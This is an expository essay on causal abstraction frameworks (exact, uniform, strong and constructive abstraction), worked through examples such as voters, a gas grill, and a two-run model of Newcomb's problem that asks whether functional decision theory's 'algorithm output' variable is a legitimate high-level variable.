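# Causal abstraction and the output of an algorithm as a single high-level variable

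## Causal models and the problem of one program running in two places

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018) point out in *Abstracting Causal Models* that a political scientist can analyse an election voter by voter or in terms of groups such as midwestern blue-collar workers. The voter-by-voter description is the low-level model, and the description with groups is the high-level model. A good high-level model should fit the facts when nobody interferes and also correctly predict what happens when someone changes one of its variables.

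The output of an algorithm looks like a natural coarse variable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Their designs may differ, but both show 7336 if they work properly, and people speak of "the answer" without asking which device it came from. It is less clear whether anyone can intervene on that one answer, because the calculators are separate objects, and a cosmic ray that strikes the circuits of one does not affect the other.

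This becomes a difficulty in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Now suppose that the player chooses by running a program f, and that the predictor makes its forecast by running f on its own machine with the same description of the problem. There are then two runs of f, where a run is one physical execution of an algorithm at a place and a time. Each run has its own return value, or output, and the question is whether the player can reason as if there were only one.

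### Equations, contexts and interventions

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, each context determines exactly one set of values that satisfies all the equations, and that set is the model's solution in the context.

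The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill whose knob has settings from 0 to 3. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting. If the igniter is pressed, the flame equals the gas level. The flame determines how well the meat cooks. In the context where the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed, the meat is in place and the knob is at 3, the solution is a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

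Unlike the equations of ordinary algebra, these equations have a direction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes them with the assignment sign := to show that causes stand on the right and the effect on the left. The direction matters when someone intervenes. A hard intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it so that the flame burns at 1 regardless of the gas level. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the flame does not appear in the equation for the gas.

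Someone who observes a flame of 1, and knows that nobody has tampered with the grill, can conclude that the knob is at 1, since the original equations allow no other setting. That inference fails after do(flame=1), because the flame no longer depends on the knob. Observing a variable can therefore give information about both its causes and its effects, while intervening on it changes only its effects.

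Comparing two models also requires a list of allowed interventions, the ones the models have to agree about. Beckers and Halpern leave the choice of list open. It might, for example, include only interventions on variables we control.

### The two-run model

Let P be the return value of the predictor's run and A the return value of the player's run. In both cases 1 means "take the opaque box only" and 0 means "take both". B is 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and U is the player's payoff in dollars. The program text that the two machines share is exogenous. Only one feature of it matters, namely what a working machine returns when it executes that text on this problem, so a variable T with the values 1 and 0 can stand for it. The equations are:

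- P = T
- A = T
- B = P
- U = 1,000,000 B + 1,000 (1 − A)

B depends on P and not on A, because the predictor fills the box before the player chooses. For the same reason, Sjölander draws no arrow from act to prediction. He also draws none from prediction to act, because the player does not see the prediction.

The model has two contexts. If T=1, both runs return 1, the box is full, and the player gets 1,000,000. If T=0, both runs return 0, the box is empty, and the player gets 1,000. But P and A are separate variables, each with its own equation, so they have four combinations of values, each with a payoff.

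| P (predictor's run) | A (player's run) | Opaque box | Payoff U | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | full | 1,000,000 | without interference if T=1 |
| 1 | 0 | full | 1,001,000 | only by an intervention |
| 0 | 1 | empty | 0 | only by an intervention |
| 0 | 0 | empty | 1,000 | without interference if T=0 |

The two middle rows are physically possible. In the context T=1, suppose a technician overwrites the output of the player's machine after f has finished, which is do(A=0). The predictor's machine has already returned 1 and the box is full, so the player gets 1,001,000. If the technician instead overwrites the output of the predictor's machine, which is do(P=0), the box stays empty, the player leaves the transparent box behind, and the payoff is 0.

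A player who has not finished running f may not know what it returns. Say she assigns probability q to the context T=1, with 0 < q < 1. If she learns that A=1, she can infer T=1 and a payoff of 1,000,000 dollars; if she learns that A=0, she can infer a payoff of 1,000. But under the intervention do(A=1), the probability of a full box is still q, so the expected payoff is 1,000,000q. Under do(A=0), it is 1,000,000q + 1,000. With q = 0.5, the expected payoffs are 500,000 and 501,000 dollars, and the gap is 1,000 dollars for every q.

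The same split between observing and setting a variable occurs where no program is involved. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. The deficiency raises both her chance of eating a banana and her chance of a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas have no effect on migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. If she intervenes on her own eating, it is 0.26 either way. If a banana is worth 1 unit of utility and a migraine −20, conditioning gives an expected utility of about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, while intervention gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining. Intervention therefore favors eating the banana, which is what most people would advise.

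### What the player evaluates under each decision theory

Under evidential decision theory, the player treats her act as evidence and compares the expected payoff given A=1 with the expected payoff given A=0. In the two-run model, these are 1,000,000 and 1,000, so she takes one box.

Under causal decision theory, she compares do(A=1) with do(A=0). Her act does not change the forecast, so taking both boxes earns her 1,000 dollars more than taking one.

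Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she asks what would follow if the decision function she is computing returned 1, and what would follow if it returned 0. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." She supposes that the predictor's run changes along with her own, so she compares the first and last rows of the table and takes one box.

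In this model the evidential and the functional player compare the same two rows. They disagree in cases like Cheryl's. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss one in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. They agree with causal decision theory and recommend smoking, because the cancer, unlike the predictor, does not compute anything about the choice. They call the relation between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe such systems as having identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

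In the causal graphs for the two-run model and for Cheryl's migraine, the correlation comes from the same structure, a common cause with two effects and no arrow between them. If a single variable may stand for both effects in the first case but not in the second, the justification has to come from something the graph does not show, namely what the variables are and which interventions on them matter.

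A player might also be unsure which run she is. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulated player could not tell herself apart from the real one. Let r be her probability that she is the predictor's run. If she is, returning 1 rather than 0 gains the real player 1,000,000; if she is not, it costs 1,000. Provided she cares about the real player's winnings, taking one box is better when r exceeds 1/1001. Since this reasoning is causal throughout, Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends one box in this scenario. But his argument does not need a single variable for both runs, because the player sets only one run, whichever it is, and leaves the other alone. From now on, suppose that the player knows which run is hers.

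### Is there a variable for what f returns?

Functional decision theory does need such a variable, F, which is the return value of f wherever f runs. In the graphs that its proponents draw for Newcomb's problem, a node for the output of the player's algorithm has arrows to both the act and the prediction. The player evaluates do(F=1) and do(F=0) exactly as a causal decision theorist evaluates do(A=1) and do(A=0).

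The proponents take this graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not yet clear how to construct one, or whether anybody can do so satisfactorily within the framework of Judea Pearl, who introduced the do-notation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds that a functional decision theorist has to know the effects of interventions on logical variables rather than physical ones, and that nobody can yet explain how she would learn these effects, even in principle. Causal abstraction suggests starting more modestly, with P and A as ordinary physical variables that have ordinary interventions, and asking whether F is a legitimate coarse variable built from them.

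It would be easy to mistake F for the program text. If someone swaps the text before either machine starts, both return values change together, and there is nothing mysterious about it. In the two-run model this is a change of context, because T is exogenous. Sjölander has a comparable variable inside his model, the player's decision theory, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. He asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. Suppose that causal players take both boxes and evidential players take one. Then the causal theory earns more on average only if switching people to it raises the probability of a "both boxes" forecast by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the payoffs above. That is a sensible question about which program to install. The player running f has a different one, since for her the text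 stays as it is and the supposition concerns what it returns. (Whether such a supposition even makes sense for a mathematical function is a further problem, separate from whether someone can set the outputs of two machines.)

Not every way of merging P and A works. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. P + A has this problem because it equals 1 in both middle rows of the table, where the payoffs are 1,001,000 and 0, so setting the sum to 1 does not determine the payoff.

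F has an obvious value in the first and last rows, where the runs agree. The natural way to carry out do(F=1) is a joint setting, an intervention that gives every run the same return value. Here that is do(P=1, A=1), which yields 1,000,000 in both contexts. But the physical model also permits single-run settings such as do(A=0), which fix only one run. These can produce the middle rows, where "what f returns" has no evident value. The question is whether we can compute a variable F from the runs' return values so that do(F=1) and do(F=0) each have one definite effect on the box and the payoff, and which interventions on individual runs must be on or off the allowed list for this to hold.

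## Exact and uniform transformations

F has definite effects if and only if a high-level model that contains F agrees with the low-level model of the separate runs. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) proposed a general test of such agreement, which they call an exact transformation.

### Two routes to one distribution

The test applies to models with a list of allowed interventions and a probability distribution over contexts. A state is a full assignment of values to the endogenous variables. Each context has one solution, so a distribution over contexts yields a distribution over states. L(i) is the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and H(j) is the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. In the two-run model, if the context T=1 has probability q, L(do(A=0)) assigns probability q to the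 state with a payoff of $1,001,000 and 1 − q to the state with a payoff of $1,000.

Two functions connect the models. The state map τ sends each low-level state to a high-level state, and the intervention map ω sends each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if ω is surjective and order-preserving and if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

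τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)).

On the left-hand side, τ acts on a whole distribution, giving each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that τ maps to it.

The two sides of the equation are two ways to get from an intervention i to a distribution over high-level states. The first is to carry out i in the low-level model, compute the resulting distribution over low-level states, and convert it to a distribution over high-level states with τ. The second is to translate i into ω(i) and carry that out in the high-level model, which gives the distribution directly. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of heating a gas. The first method changes the motions of all the particles and then computes temperature and pressure from them, while the second uses a model without particles. If the two methods agree for every allowed intervention, someone who cares only about temperature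 and pressure can always use the second.

Surjectivity means that every allowed high-level intervention is the image of at least one allowed low-level intervention. Without it, the high-level model could include interventions that nobody can carry out. For example, do(F=1) can be allowed only if some allowed intervention on the machines maps to it.

### Why the intervention map has to preserve order

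One intervention extends another if it sets every variable the other sets, to the same values, and perhaps sets more variables as well. For example, do(P=1, A=1) extends do(P=1), and every intervention extends the empty one, which sets nothing. The map ω preserves order if ω(j) extends ω(i) whenever j extends i.

A high-level model should preserve the fact that one intervention adds to another. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, someone removes one of a room's two light bulbs, then removes the other without putting the first one back. A high-level model of the room should also treat the second step as an addition to the first.

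They construct a case in which the two routes agree but this still goes wrong. X1 is always 1, X2 varies at random, and a third variable depends on their sum. The high-level model keeps the sum S and the third variable. The sum is 1 after do(X2=0) and 0 after do(X1=0, X2=0), so an intervention map that sends these to do(S=1) and do(S=0) satisfies the equation. But an experimenter can get from the first low-level intervention to the second just by also setting X1 to 0, whereas in the high-level model she would have to undo do(S=1) before carrying out do(S=0).

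In a variant, X2 is set to −X1, so the sum is 0 without intervention but varies after do(X2=0). The equation then allows ω to map the empty intervention to do(S=0), and do(X2=0) to the empty intervention. The high-level model would therefore describe the untouched system as manipulated, and the system under do(X2=0) as untouched. Order preservation and surjectivity together rule this out, because they require every allowed high-level intervention to extend the image of the low-level empty intervention. If the high-level empty intervention is allowed, it must be that image.

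*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) still includes the requirement in its definition of an exact transformation. Lorenz and Tull (2026) leave it out of their definition in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, but suggest that a stronger condition may be more natural. Under that condition, ω maps two interventions in succession to their counterparts in succession, which implies that ω preserves order.

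### Ninety-nine voters in three groups

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with 99 people who vote for or against a proposition. The campaign for it can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote, and one for the number of yes votes. Each voter also has an exogenous variable that determines their vote under each combination of advertisements.

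The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33, for example older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. It replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each group, G1, G2 and G3, and the overall total with a binary variable for the winner. The state map adds up each group's votes and checks whether the overall total exceeds 49. The only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, which appear in both models, so ω leaves each intervention unchanged.

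Suppose the campaign airs only the first advertisement. On the low-level route, the modeller computes 99 votes and then counts them by group. On the high-level route, she puts the same choice of advertisements into the equations for G1, G2 and G3, which Lorenz and Tull write out. The equation for G1 computes what each of the 33 members would do, given the advertisements and that member's exogenous value, and adds up the answers, so the two routes give the same result.

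They would not agree if the list also included interventions on individual voters. Beckers and Halpern point out that it is unclear which high-level intervention could correspond to making voter 3 vote yes. Suppose each member of the first group votes yes with probability 0.5, so G1 has a mean of 16.5. If a canvasser makes voter 3 vote yes without influencing anyone else, the mean rises to 17, but G1 can still vary. No hard intervention in the high-level model does this. Setting G1 would make it constant, setting G2 or G3 would leave its mean at 16.5, and changing the advertisements would alter something the canvasser did not change. If she instead fixes all 33 votes, 20 of them as yes, then G1 must be 20, and do(G1=20) is the obvious counterpart.

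A single-run setting such as do(A=0) raises the same difficulty for F.

The list of allowed interventions matters just as much in the general results that Rubenstein and colleagues prove. In one result, several inputs feed several outputs in a linear model. A model of the average input and the average output is an exact transformation of this linear model if one extra unit of any input raises the total output by the same amount. The allowed interventions set all the inputs at once, all the outputs at once, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their transformations would no longer be exact with a larger set of interventions.

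### Unrelated models that pass the test

Beckers and Halpern object that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Given any two models, the second is an exact transformation of the first if one context in each has probability 1, only the empty intervention is allowed, and the state map sends every state of the first model to the one state that actually occurs in the second.

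Suppose the gas grill's context is fixed so that the knob is at 3 and the meat comes out well done, and T=1 is fixed in the two-run model. Let τ map every state of the grill to the state in which both runs return 1, the box is full and the payoff is 1,000,000 dollars. Without interventions, applying τ to the grill's state gives this state with probability 1, and the two-run model is also in this state with probability 1. So the two-run model is an exact transformation of the grill, and a constant map in the other direction makes the grill an exact transformation of the two-run model.

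Beckers and Halpern object that a high-level model can be arbitrary in any context that leads only to states with probability 0 under all the allowed interventions. This problem affects F even when the state map is sensible. Suppose that T=1 is certain and that the only allowed intervention is again the empty one. The high-level model has two variables, F and the payoff, and τ takes the value of F from the player's run. Suppose also that the high-level equation sets the payoff to 1,000,000 if F=1 and 5,000,000 if F=0. The second figure is wrong, since the player gets 1,000 when both runs return 0. The model is still an exact transformation, because F=0 never occurs.

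### Uniform transformations

To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation. Given maps τ and ω, the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one if, for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes it an exact transformation.

The model with the wrong payoff fails this test. If T=0 has probability 1, the low-level model yields F=0 with a payoff of 1,000. No distribution over high-level contexts can reproduce that, because F=0 always has a payoff of 5,000,000 in the high-level model. If we correct the payoff to 1,000, the model passes, but only as a description of what happens without interventions. When the empty intervention is the only one allowed at the low level, surjectivity excludes do(F=0) and do(F=1) from the allowed high-level interventions.

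Beckers and Halpern also prove that a uniform transformation amounts to a condition that does not mention probabilities. Write L(u, i) for the single state that results from the intervention i in the low-level context u, and use H in the same way for the high-level model. The condition is that there is a context map c, from low-level to high-level contexts, such that for every u and every allowed i,

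τ(L(u, i)) = H(c(u), ω(i)).

They call such a map compatible with τ. The condition is sufficient. Given any distribution over low-level contexts, we can move the probability of each context u to c(u). The two routes agree in each context, so they also agree on the distributions.

For the converse, suppose that the transformation is uniform, and give a single low-level context u probability 1. Each allowed intervention i then determines the low-level state and its image under τ. The matching high-level distribution must give probability 1 to the set of contexts in which ω(i) leads to that image. If there are only countably many such sets across all i, their intersection also has probability 1 and cannot be empty, so c can send u to any context in it. The theorem as printed does not mention countability, although its proof relies on a proposition that assumes it. The omission makes no difference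 for a program with finitely many possible outputs on finitely many machines, because the return values can be set in only finitely many ways.

The proof also shows how much stronger the uniform condition is. An exact transformation only has to get the overall distribution right after each intervention, whereas a uniform one needs, for each low-level context, a single high-level context that gives the right result under every allowed intervention. The voter example meets this condition. In Lorenz and Tull's version, the exogenous variable for a group is the list of its 33 members' exogenous values, so each low-level context has an obvious high-level counterpart that produces the same group totals whichever advertisements the campaign airs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses the uniform transformation as its standard and proves that its high-level model meets it.

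Beckers and Halpern write that neither of the two unrelated models in their example is a uniform transformation of the other, but this is a mistake for the constant state map they describe. If c sends every context of the grill to T=1, the condition holds, because the only allowed intervention is the empty one and both sides of the equation are therefore the same state in every context. To exclude the constant map, one has to require that the state map τ reach every high-level state. Beckers and Halpern add this requirement, and a similar one for c, in a stricter relation called τ-abstraction.

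### Frameworks that leave the distribution out

Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, reply that the objection about probabilities is not valid in their framework. A causal space has one probability distribution for the undisturbed system. For each set of variables, it also has a causal kernel, which gives the distribution of the whole system after someone sets those variables to particular values. A causal space takes these kernels as given, as *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) explains, whereas a structural causal model derives the effects of interventions from its equations.

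In a structural model, the distribution over contexts affects both the undisturbed behaviour and the results of interventions, so a convenient choice of distribution can hide a disagreement between two models. A causal space specifies the undisturbed distribution separately from the kernels, which give the results of interventions. Buchholz and colleagues require the two routes to agree for the kernels, whatever the undisturbed distribution is. They also consider all interventions on the high-level variables that have low-level counterparts.

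This answers the objection about distributions, but the grill still meets the requirement. If τ is constant, the requirement constrains the high-level kernels at only one state. Suppose τ sends every low-level state to the state of the two-run model in which both runs return 1. Setting any variable in that state to the value it already has changes nothing, so the second route ends at that state. The first route ends there too, because τ sends everything there. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if the state map reaches every high-level state, and every high-level variable has a low-level counterpart, then at most one high-level causal space fits. Requiring surjectivity rules out the constant map, as it does for uniform transformations.

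Other definitions keep structural models but do not use a distribution over contexts. Lorenz and Tull treat the exogenous variables as inputs and require the two models to agree on every input. They also regard a surjective state map as essential to any kind of abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the solutions of the two models directly. It also allows τ and ω to be partial, so some states and interventions may have no high-level counterpart. The transformation fails if an intervention with a counterpart leads to a state without one. For F, τ can therefore be undefined on the states in which the two runs disagree, as long as no intervention with a counterpart leads to one of them.

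### Several levels in a row

Exact transformations compose. Suppose that a middle model M is an exact transformation of L under τ1 and ω1, and that H is an exact transformation of M under τ2 and ω2. Then for every allowed intervention i in the lowest model,

τ2(τ1(L(i))) = τ2(M(ω1(i))) = H(ω2(ω1(i))).

The first step uses the agreement between L and M, and the second uses the agreement between M and H. Surjectivity and order preservation also carry over. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for exact transformations, and Beckers and Halpern prove it for uniform ones, where the context maps also combine. In the voting example, a third model might contain only the advertisements and the winner. Rubenstein and colleagues show that removing variables from a model without causal cycles is an exact transformation if no allowed intervention sets those variables. The step from the group totals to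 the third model is therefore exact, and so is the direct step from the 99 individual votes to the winner.

In causal spaces, where a transformation can add variables as well as merge them, composing two transformations does not always give another transformation. Buchholz and colleagues give an example in which Y depends on the sum of X1 and X2. Embedding a model of X1 and Y in the full model is a transformation, and so is summarising the full model by the sum and Y. But the first followed by the second is not a transformation, because setting X1 alone does not set the sum.

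The two-run model already summarises the circuits in two machines. Exact transformations compose, so one can check separately that P and A correctly summarise the circuits and that F correctly summarises P and A, as long as both checks use the same allowed interventions on P and A.

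## Abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

A uniform transformation still lets the modeller choose the intervention map ω by hand. Beckers and Halpern show how this can go wrong with two models that have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In the first model, X2 copies X1. In the second, each variable takes its value from its own exogenous variable. The only interventions allowed are do(X1=x) in the first model and do(X1=x, X2=x) in the second. Let τ be the identity map, and let ω translate do(X1=x) into do(X1=x, X2=x), or the reverse for the opposite transformation. Both interventions result in X1=X2=x, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 affects X2 only in the first.

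The same trick works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the two-run model allows only the empty intervention and joint settings, and in a second model the prediction copies the player's choice, so that P = A instead of P = T. If τ is the identity and ω translates do(P=1, A=1) into do(A=1) and do(P=0, A=0) into do(A=0), the two routes agree in both contexts. The second model, in which the choice causes the earlier prediction, is then a uniform transformation of the two-run model, in which it does not.

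In the other counterexample, the "high-level" model has more detail than the low-level one. It adds to the gas grill model a binary variable X* that affects every other variable. If X*=1, the grill works as before. If X*=0, the equations can be anything; for example, turning up the gas could freeze the meat. τ adds X*=1 to every state of the ordinary grill, and ω leaves every intervention unchanged. The context map can always pick a context with X*=1, so the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one, even though nothing in the smaller model corresponds to X*=0.

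Beckers and Halpern deal with the extra variable by requiring τ to be surjective. They also derive ω from τ instead of picking it by hand.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

A hard intervention allows every state in which the variables it sets have their assigned values, even if the equations could not produce that state. For example, do(X1=1) allows every state in which X1 is 1. A low-level intervention counts as do(Y=y) if τ maps the states it allows onto all the high-level states in which Y=y, and no others. Y can stand for several variables or none, so a low-level intervention counts as the empty intervention if the states it allows map onto all the high-level states. If the resulting set of high-level states does not match Y=y for any choice of Y and y, the intervention has no high-level counterpart. It never has more than one, as long as every high-level variable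 has at least two possible values.

In one example, two voters, X1 and X2, each vote yes (1) or no (0), and their votes depend only on their own exogenous variables. One possible high-level variable is N, the number of yes votes. Another is R, which is 1 if anyone votes yes and 0 otherwise. The table covers every intervention on the two votes, except those that differ from a listed one only by swapping the voters.

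| Low-level intervention | Votes left open (X1, X2) | Counterpart if the variable is N | Counterpart if the variable is R |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | all four combinations | empty | empty |
| do(X1=0) | (0,0), (0,1) | none | empty |
| do(X1=1) | (1,0), (1,1) | none | do(R=1) |
| do(X1=0, X2=0) | (0,0) | do(N=0) | do(R=0) |
| do(X1=1, X2=0) | (1,0) | do(N=1) | do(R=1) |
| do(X1=1, X2=1) | (1,1) | do(N=2) | do(R=1) |

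After do(X1=1), N can be 1 or 2. The intervention narrows the possible values of N without fixing N, so it has no high-level counterpart. The same is true of making voter 3 vote yes in the 99-voter model.

The derived map preserves order automatically. If one intervention extends another, it allows fewer low-level states and therefore fewer high-level states. So if both interventions have high-level counterparts, the counterpart of the first extends the counterpart of the second.

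### Abstraction and strong abstraction

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level model if three conditions hold, where τ maps low-level states to high-level states and determines a map ω between interventions. First, τ is surjective. Second, there is a surjective map from low-level to high-level contexts such that, for every low-level context and allowed intervention, applying τ to the resulting low-level state gives the same state as running the high-level model with the corresponding context and intervention. Third, the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images under ω of the allowed low-level ones. The definition doesn't involve probabilities, but every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation.

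The copying model and the unrelated model are not τ-abstractions of each other under the identity map, because do(X1=0) would have to map to itself, which the unrelated model does not allow. The model with backward causation also fails, because do(P=1, A=1) must now map to itself rather than to do(A=1). The larger grill fails because τ maps no state to one with X*=0.

The modeller still chooses which low-level interventions to allow. Strong τ-abstraction removes this choice by allowing every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. It also requires every high-level intervention to be the counterpart of at least one low-level intervention.

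The vote count N meets this standard, but R does not. Suppose voter 1 would vote yes and voter 2 would vote no. Without intervention R is 1, and after do(X1=0) it is 0. Both the empty intervention and do(X1=0) map to the empty intervention on R, but the high-level model can give only one result for that intervention in a given context. If we exclude do(X1=0) and do(X2=0) from the allowed interventions, R gives an ordinary τ-abstraction.

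Beckers and Halpern give a physics example with the same problem. An object has a mass, a velocity and a height, which the low-level model treats as unrelated. The high-level model has only the kinetic energy, ½ × mass × velocity², and the potential energy, 9.81 × mass × height. Setting the mass to 2 counts as the empty intervention, because the velocity and the height can still be anything, which leaves both energies open. But in the context where mass, velocity and height are all 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81 without an intervention, and 1 and 19.62 when the mass is set to 2. The example fails only the agreement requirement of strong abstraction, although Beckers and Halpern write that it fails both requirements. Every high-level intervention has a source. Setting the mass and the velocity, for instance, fixes the kinetic energy and leaves the potential energy open.

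The other requirement fails in their example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half, each with a range from 0 to 5,000. Fixing the upper count requires fixing every pixel in the upper half, including the upper-left quarter, which also belongs to the left half. If *a* pixels in that quarter are black, the left count can only be between *a* and *a* + 2,500, so no low-level intervention sets the upper count and leaves the left count completely open. The only high-level interventions that correspond to a low-level one set both counts. Some pairs of counts, such as 5,000 and 0, are impossible, so one has to remove them from the high-level states to make τ surjective. Even then, no low-level intervention sets only the upper count to 2,500, because it would have to leave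 every left count from 0 to 5,000 possible. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined does give a strong abstraction.

In a third example, X1, X2 and X3 are unrelated binary variables. Y1 is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2 is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Every high-level intervention corresponds to at least one low-level intervention. For example, do(X1=0, X3=0) sets Y1 to 0 and allows Y2 to be 0 or 1. But do(X3=0) allows all four combinations of Y1 and Y2, so it counts as the empty intervention. In the context where only X3 would be 1, Y1 and Y2 are both 1 without an intervention and both 0 after do(X3=0).

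### What a shorter list of interventions gives up

All three of these high-level models are τ-abstractions for a suitable list of allowed interventions, which is why the weaker notion can be useful. How much it establishes depends on which interventions the modeller has left off the list.

In the energy example, Beckers and Halpern allow only the empty intervention and those that set mass, velocity and height together. When an intervention sets all three, the corresponding high-level intervention sets every high-level variable to the matching value, so intervening before or after mapping to the high-level model gives the same result whatever the equations are. Only the case with no intervention therefore tests whether the models agree. The restriction also leaves no intervention that sets just one of the energies.

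For the variables with the shared X3, they allow only interventions that include X3=0. This leaves more to test, since one can still set X1 and X2 separately and compare the results. However, the high-level model then describes only a system in which X3 is held at 0, and the empty low-level intervention is no longer allowed.

### Constructive abstraction

In all three examples, two high-level variables share part of the low-level model (the mass, the upper-left quarter, or X3). Constructive abstraction does not allow this. It is strong abstraction with the further requirement that the low-level variables divide into separate cells, one for each high-level variable, and that a merge map determines each high-level variable from its own cell alone. Some low-level variables may be left over, and Geiger and colleagues call these "forgotten".

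Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, build state maps in this way. In their nutrition example, the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish form one cell, and the merge map converts them to calories by the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. The dish and the customer's body mass index each have their own cell, and the high-level model omits the restaurant. They also require that no causal path leave a cell and return to it through an outside variable, because such a path would create a cycle in the high-level model.

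If the cells are separate and the merge maps are surjective, every high-level intervention comes from some low-level intervention, because one can set all the variables in the relevant cells. The two routes can still give different results, as they do for R, whose cell contains both votes.

The requirement of separate cells also restricts the graphs for functional decision theory, which have one node for the algorithm's output (F) and others for the act (A) and the prediction (P). If F is computed from P and A, a constructive abstraction can include F in place of them but not alongside them, because F shares low-level variables with both. This overlap makes the combination F=1, A=0 impossible, much like an upper count of 5,000 with a left count of 0.

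Other work defines abstraction by grouping the nodes of a causal graph. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) extends this method to graphs in which some variables are dropped. Suppose smoking and air pollution cause tar deposits, which in turn cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. If the modeller drops the tar, the new graph needs arrows from both causes to both illnesses, plus a sign that the illnesses have a common influence. Otherwise the illnesses would wrongly appear independent once smoking and pollution are known. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that these graphs correspond to consistent abstractions whose merge maps lose no information. N does lose information, because it gives the same value to (1,0) and (0,1).

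They also state that constructive abstraction is equivalent to another definition, α-abstraction, if every low-level state arises in some context. An α-abstraction specifies the cells and merge maps directly, and the two routes must agree for interventions on whole cells. The equivalence depends on which interventions one compares. For example, R passes the whole-cell test, which excludes do(X1=0) because it sets only half of its cell, but fails Beckers and Halpern's test, which includes do(X1=0).

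Lorenz and Tull also define constructive abstraction with whole cells. They use category theory to express the agreement of the two routes as a "natural transformation", a family of maps that fit together across all the questions one can ask of a model. They distinguish "upward" abstractions, which translate particular low-level interventions into high-level ones, from "downward" abstractions, which start from the high-level variable to be set and look up its cell. The derived map ω goes upward, but constructive abstraction in their account goes downward, so it never involves an intervention on half a cell. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) similarly describes the requirement as consistency for all high-level interventions.

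This difference matters for F because a single-run setting fixes only part of the cell containing P and A. A test restricted to whole cells leaves that setting out, whereas Beckers and Halpern's test includes it whenever it has a counterpart.

Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter, "mechanism-level" version, in which each high-level equation must match a particular combination of low-level equations, in addition to the model as a whole matching the results of interventions. They point out that Englberger and Dhami (2025) independently arrived at essentially the same version in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, although the definition in that paper needs a correction.

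### Soft interventions

Making voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart among hard interventions, but it makes the group total equal to 1 plus the number of yes votes among the other 32 members. This change to the total's equation is a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with another that need not be constant. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to such cases, provided that the new equation does not add causes.

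A soft intervention in the low-level model can be a hard one in the high-level model. For example, if the high-level model represents only whether each integer is even, then doubling any integer amounts to setting its high-level variable to "even".

However, ω may no longer be unique when high-level interventions are soft. Suppose the equations never make the integers X1 and X2 both odd, and a soft intervention replaces the equation for X3 with X1 + X2. This sum is even when both integers are even or both are odd. One high-level equation could make the third variable "even" whenever the first two match, and another could do so only when both are even. Both equations fit, because they differ only when both integers are odd, which never happens. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring agreement for every combination of endogenous values, including those that no context produces.

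### Does strong abstraction imply constructive abstraction?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions", which they do not specify. Their examples of overlap support the conjecture, since none is a strong abstraction.

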